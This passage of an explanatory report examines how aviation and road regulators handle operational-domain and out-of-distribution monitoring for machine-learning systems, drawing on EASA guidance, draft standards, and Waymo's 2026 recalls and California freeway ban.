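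EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their limits. A monitor can check a single altitude reading against a range, but it needs many readings to judge a distribution. For example, if a drone flies at 22 metres for a month, every reading is within the permitted range, but together the readings differ greatly from training data collected mostly at 40 metres. EXP-05 does not specify how many readings the monitor should collect or how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

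Developers have a similar difficulty before deployment. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds that existing methods measure how much of the ODD a data set covers, but not whether the data follow the distribution the ODD prescribes. If nobody has checked the distribution of the training data, comparing runtime inputs with the prescribed distribution gives little evidence of what the model has learned.

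The remaining objectives concern the response. EXP-19 assumes that a user can act on a warning. SRM-01 and SRM-02 cover the risk that remains after the developer has met the other objectives. A typical form of added protection is a conventional backup system that takes over from the learned one. The objectives do not require a backup in every case, but without one, someone has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

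### What the objectives leave open

None of these objectives sets an alarm threshold, an acceptable share of missed OOD inputs or a maximum false-alarm rate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* reports that there are also no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. One aircraft maker could therefore require its OOD monitor to catch 40% of foggy images, while another requires 95%.

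Some of this freedom is sensible, because a missed alarm matters less for a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot than for one that finds the runway. EASA scales its objectives to the risk, but someone still has to choose a number for each system.

One way to derive it starts from the safety target. For large aeroplanes, the usual limit for failures with "major" effects is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or one in 100,000 hours. Suppose an aircraft meets conditions that make its learned component fail with such effects once in 1,000 flight hours, and that every alarm leads to a safe response. The share of these events that the monitor may miss is then at most

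10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 0.01

or 1%. If the conditions occur once in 100 hours, the limit falls to 0.1%. To show with about 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of events, engineers would need around 300 independent events without a single miss, because

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05

In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the OOD monitor missed 60% of images with light fog. Not all of those images caused errors, so the figures are not directly comparable, but this kind of monitor would need to be much better before such a safety argument could rely on it alone.

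It is unclear whether regulators would accept this calculation. Engineers normally apply failure probabilities to hardware that breaks at random. For software, they choose how rigorously to develop and verify it, because a program with a given error makes the same error every time. A learned detector fits neither category well. Its computation may be repeatable, but nobody can list the images on which it will fail, so in practice its errors have to be estimated as rates.

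### EASA's proposed rules

EASA used Issue 02 of the concept paper as the basis for drafting formal rules. The first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

The proposal had not become law by autumn 2026. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal that September, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second NPA would follow in 2026, but the September paper's list of the agency's recent AI work does not include it.

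The AI Act supports the two monitoring duties only indirectly. It requires that high-risk systems are robust and that the people who oversee them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance, but it does not mention ODDs or OOD detection. If the final aviation rules contain both duties, the duties will come from EASA's own framework rather than from the Act.

EASA's later summaries keep the general idea of monitoring but are less specific than DA-02. In the September paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain" and includes performance monitoring in AI assurance. It also suggests that authorities ask how developers detect data drift, a gradual change in the inputs after deployment. The paper does not mention a check for individual OOD inputs. This omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the paper is a short outline for foreign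 authorities and leaves out most of the detailed objectives. Drift detection would be a poor substitute for such a check. A developer can look for drift in recorded data weeks after a flight, but a landing aircraft must check whether the current image is usable during the landing itself.

Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, summarise the guidance as asking for both "mandatory supervision of the environmental conditions during operation" and a check that operating conditions match the training distribution. "Mandatory" is too strong because the guidance is a concept paper, though the word may become accurate if the duties pass into law.

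Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published in June 2026, extends Issue 02, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA's September paper still listed Issue 03 as proposed. It adds advanced automation, in which the user may supervise from a distance or be absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Under advanced automation, there may be no one to act on a warning like the one in EXP-19. The monitor's alarm then has to start a fallback automatically, and the extra protection in SRM-01 and SRM-02 becomes much harder to do without.

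### The industry standard ED-324 / ARP6983

Aviation rules often leave the details to industry standards. EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, and SAE International are jointly writing one for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, cited earlier on novelties and inliers, describes its approach as a cornerstone of the future standard. EASA's list of things to look for when defining an ODD under DA-03 also includes novelties and inliers.

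Publication of the standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave a target of June 2026. A first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's web page, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA has already referred to a draft of the standard in NPA 2025-07, so changes to one text may require changes to the other.

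According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after deployment, and only up to design assurance level C. These levels run from A, the most rigorous, to E. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on a large passenger aircraft, but EUROCAE notes in its account of another working group that it may need only level C on many small aircraft. A learned component might therefore be allowed in a small aeroplane under the new standard, while the same use in an airliner would be outside its scope.

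Established aviation practice sometimes allows engineers to develop a component to a lower level if an independent backup protects against its failures. A level C runway detector could form part of a more critical function, provided that the backup and the monitor that activates it meet the higher level. An ODD monitor made of simple rules has an advantage because engineers can develop it as conventional software, while a learned monitor would itself face the level C limit.

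The restriction to labelled examples also affects OOD monitors. Engineers train an autoencoder to rebuild images without using labels, so the standard's first issue appears not to cover an autoencoder monitor, even if it covers the detector that the monitor protects. Unmanned Airspace reported that NPA 2025-07 also covers learning without labels, so the proposed rules could cover an autoencoder monitor that the standard does not. The drone's four image measures avoid this problem because each is an ordinary formula with limits that engineers can review.

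The document will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue, although EUROCAE plans a gap analysis by June 2027. Controllers trained this way are among those that most need input checks, because their own actions can lead them into situations that did not occur in training.

The presentation takes the traditional view that a deployed model is software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The same slide also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. These positions are hard to combine for an input monitor, because its threshold always trades missed inputs against false alarms. The most natural way to reconcile them is to count the monitor as correct if it meets stated miss and false-alarm rates, but this again requires someone to specify those rates.

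### The road rules

Road regulation concentrates on what a vehicle does at the edge of its ODD. The vocabulary comes from SAE International's J3016. At level 3, an automated driving system has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD and prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, early enough for that person to respond. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody takes over. J3016 is a classification and imposes no legal requirements on its own.

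EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, turns similar ideas into requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. The driving system must determine whether its activation conditions are met, detect when one no longer holds, and anticipate exits from the ODD. When it reaches the ODD boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any on-board or remote operator.

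The regulation also lists conditions that the system has to recognise, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings, road type, number of lanes and geographical area. A clock and a map can supply some of these, but detecting fog and faded markings will probably require a learned classifier. The manufacturer sets the measurable limits. As in aviation, the law does not set an acceptable rate at which the system may fail to detect that it has left its operational design domain.

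An older UN rule shows how a regulator can control the timing of an alarm without prescribing the monitor. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the system knows in advance that it will have to stop operating, for example because the motorway ends, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still come to a standstill before that point. It normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for the driver before it begins the stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), with braking at 4 m/s², the request must therefore come at least

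36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 m

before the end of the motorway. A map makes this easy. For an event that the system could not foresee, such as a sudden fog bank, the request has to come when the system detects it, which may be far too late for a car to stop before the fog.

The UN is extending this approach to automated driving in general. In January 2026 its working party on automated vehicles endorsed a draft regulation and sent it to the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules. The draft builds on 2024 guidelines, under which a driving system should recognise its ODD conditions, respond when one is no longer met and anticipate planned exits from the ODD. Manufacturers also have to argue in a safety case that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

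J3016 and the EU regulation do not name OOD detection, and the UN work also states the duty in terms of ODD conditions, but some of their other requirements overlap with OOD detection. For example, the EU regulation requires a driving system to detect malfunctions and abnormal operation. A camera covered in mud could count as a malfunction, so a carmaker might use an OOD monitor to meet that requirement. If a clean camera records an unfamiliar kind of vehicle on a permitted road in good weather, nothing has malfunctioned and the car is still within its ODD. The car must still drive safely, but no separate rule requires it to recognise that such vehicles were absent from its model's training data.

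### Why the two sectors differ

The difference arises partly because the sectors define an ODD differently. In road rules, the ODD applies to the whole driving system, so leaving it calls for a change in how the vehicle drives. EASA's ODD covers only the component that contains the model, so leaving it may require no manoeuvre, as in the last 20 metres of the drone's landing.

Road regulators also try to avoid prescribing a technology. A rule about stopping in snow applies to any driving system, whether it runs hand-written software or a single neural network, but a rule about training data applies only to systems trained on data. EASA wrote its concept paper specifically for machine learning, so it could name the model's weaknesses directly. The drawback of the road approach is that an unfamiliar input becomes one hazard among many in the manufacturer's safety case, and an assessor has to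 know enough to ask about it.

The gap could narrow, because the AI Act also requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in future rules for automated vehicles. Those requirements do not mention OOD detection, so road regulators would have to add a requirement for it themselves. For now, a carmaker could leave an OOD monitor out of a driverless shuttle without breaching any specific rule, as long as its safety case was sound without one. A developer who removed the monitor from a landing aid would have to explain the removal to EASA under DA-02.

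## How have operating limits held up on public roads?

An operating limit protects people only if the car, or the company running it, recognises the excluded condition and responds properly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had repeated trouble with both steps in 2026. One of its cars drove into a flooded road, and many others entered closed freeway lanes. In response, the company and California's regulator narrowed where the cars could drive.

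Much of the evidence comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Waymo owns the recalled cars, so a recall can be a software update or a new restriction.

| Filed in 2026 | Vehicles | Problem | Response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,791 | Cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Weather and map restrictions, final remedy in development |
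| 17 June | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Software update and better information on planned closures |
| 19 November | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips, remedy in development |
| 19 November | 4,488 | Cars responded poorly to people directing traffic by hand | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The May and June reports are evidence about how operating limits work in a large fleet. They cannot show that an ODD monitor or an OOD monitor failed, because they contain no information on whether the cars had either one.

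### A flooded road

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but drove on. Entering such water can make a vehicle lose control.

The car had recognised a possible hazard, but its response was inadequate. The software also needed a rule for what to do when the water might be impassable, so a better flood detector alone might not have helped. Even the obvious response, stopping, risks a collision from behind on a fast road.

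The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict the cars' "approved scope of operation", excluding more of the conditions in which they were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This works much like narrowing an ODD, since a car that stays off a flood-prone road during a storm does not have to judge how deep the water is.

The restriction can keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry, and it doesn't cover a flood from a burst water main on a sunny day. It was only an interim measure, and NHTSA later reminded Waymo that the company still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

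### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo issued the June recall after its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six of the entries were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

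On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The report lists no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries.

Waymo attributed the defect to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report does not divide the 13 entries between these causes, which call for different remedies. A car that does not recognise a closed lane needs better perception or outside information. If it recognises the closure but enters the lane to avoid something else, the fault is in how it ranks dangers. In that case, an ODD monitor could raise a correct alarm without changing the car's behaviour, unless the planning software gave the alarm enough weight.

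An OOD monitor might not have raised an alarm in either case. Cones and roadworks are common, so a company that has driven for years in several cities probably has many images of them in its training data. A scene can resemble that data and still contain a lane that the car must not enter.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars that run the same software and meet the same layout are likely to make the same mistake, so engineers cannot treat the entries as 13 independent failures. But once one car or a remote worker notices the mistake, the company can route the rest of the fleet around the site.

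The June remedy addressed both causes. New software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. As part of a staged response, it also made a car slow down when it detected that it *might* be in one. Waymo also made changes outside the software to better identify planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered a zone.

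Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

### California's freeway ban

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Highway 280.

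In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all lanes to hold back the vehicles behind it, often so that workers can clear debris or a crash further on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan uses this example to argue that driving is partly social behaviour. Most drivers who have never seen a traffic break still understand that they should stay behind the patrol car. A traffic break is another condition that an ODD monitor cannot sense directly, so software has to infer from the vehicles' movements and lights that the police have closed the road ahead.

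California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways from 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

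Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so a human could take over.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, for the DMV to lift the ban, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD. On this reading, a car approaching a construction zone is still inside its ODD, so a failure there is a performance failure, and a monitor that checked only for ODD exits could correctly raise no alarm. The ban narrowed the ODD by removing the type of road on which these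 failures had occurred.

### The November recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which draws on the recall documents, reports that the closed-lane recall covers eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The DMV's three entries on 5 November are presumably among the eight, unless one of the accounts has the wrong date.

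Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. The stated cause was again partly a recognition failure, with the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

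Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, but the other recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. In such a case, a car has to retain the last instruction or wait, even though its sensors no longer detect the officer.

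Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, a count that includes cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. The higher figure is more likely to be right. The June recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars, also had a count of 3,871, so someone probably carried that number over by mistake.

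### Which limits are easy to enforce

The restrictions in these cases depend on very different kinds of information.

| Restriction | What has to be known | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off freeways | The car's position and the type of road | Wrong position or map |
| Avoid flood-prone fast roads in bad weather | Weather data and a map of risky roads | A flood without a warning |
| Avoid planned closures | An accurate, current list of closures | Work that starts early, moves or never reaches the list |
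| Stay out of closed lanes | What the cones, signs and barriers ahead mean | The car misreads the scene, or ranks another danger higher |
| Obey people directing traffic | Who is in charge and what a gesture means | The person is hidden or the gesture is ambiguous |

The first restriction is the simplest to verify because checking it takes only a position and a map. It also removes the hardest recognition task, since a car that stays off freeways does not have to recognise a closed freeway lane. This helps explain why both Waymo and the DMV chose it when more targeted measures had not worked.

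A broad restriction reduces availability more than a narrow one. The ban stops all freeway trips, though most presumably involve no closed lane that a car could enter, and passengers may face longer journeys. The cars now make those journeys on streets with more intersections, cyclists and pedestrians, so the ban doesn't remove all risk. Whether it reduces total injuries depends on how dangerous the replacement routes are.

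Moving back from a broad limit to a narrow one requires evidence that the narrow one works, and a quiet period provides little. The first entries in the November recall came more than three months after cars began returning to freeways in June. Suppose, for illustration, that a car wrongly enters a closure once in every 200 times it passes one. The chance that a fleet passes 300 closures without a mistake is still

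0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.22

or more than one in five. Mistakes that cluster at particular sites make a quiet period even less informative, because a hundred cars passing the same well-marked closure test little more than one layout.

Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is also investigating nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop them from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

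### Setting the failures beside the crash record

Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, over the miles the cars have driven without a human driver.

These figures are compatible with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard. A crash rate averages over all roads and weather, so it can be low even if the cars handle one rare condition badly. Freeway service was available in only five of Waymo's 15 metropolitan areas and stopped twice in 2026, so the average may mostly reflect other roads. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything also does not add to the crash count.

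The absence of collisions in closed lanes is reassuring, but the numbers are small. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none in the 11 entries of the November recall would be

0.76¹¹ = 0.05

so the record is compatible with a collision risk of anywhere up to about 24% per entry. The true risk may be far lower, since the cars can still see and avoid obstacles in a closed lane. But 11 entries cannot establish that, especially when several happened on the same day and perhaps at the same site. People on foot also work in these zones and do not expect traffic, so regulators have good reason to act before the first injury.

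The crash record is therefore more useful for judging whether the cars have made travel safer on average, and the recall reports for finding where the cars' operating limits are weak.

### Limits in cars with a driver

Mercedes-Benz built a much narrower set of limits into Drive Pilot, a system it launched in Germany in May 2022. Drive Pilot drives in heavy motorway traffic while the person in the driver's seat does something else. At launch, it worked only on suitable stretches of motorway at speeds up to 60 km/h. A detailed digital map supplied the road type, and a moisture sensor in the wheel well helped the car detect a wet road. In tunnels, at construction sites or in bad weather, the system prompted the driver to take over.

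Most of these conditions have a sensor or a map behind them, which makes the design closer to the German Aerospace Center's drone than to a robotaxi. The low top speed also makes a late discovery less serious. With the 10-second handover and braking at 4 m/s² used earlier for UN Regulation No. 157, a car at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) needs

16.7 × 10 + 16.7² / (2 × 4) = 167 + 35 = 202 m

to come to a stop, compared with 524 metres at 130 km/h. The price is a system that is useful mainly in traffic jams, although Mercedes-Benz later raised the limit to 95 km/h.

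Tesla's driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving, works on a far wider range of roads but requires the driver to supervise it at all times. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

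Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras, so it has to detect poor visibility from the same images it uses to drive. Severe glare may be easy to recognise because it saturates part of the image, but thin fog or dust is harder because it can hide a distant pedestrian while the nearby road still looks normal.
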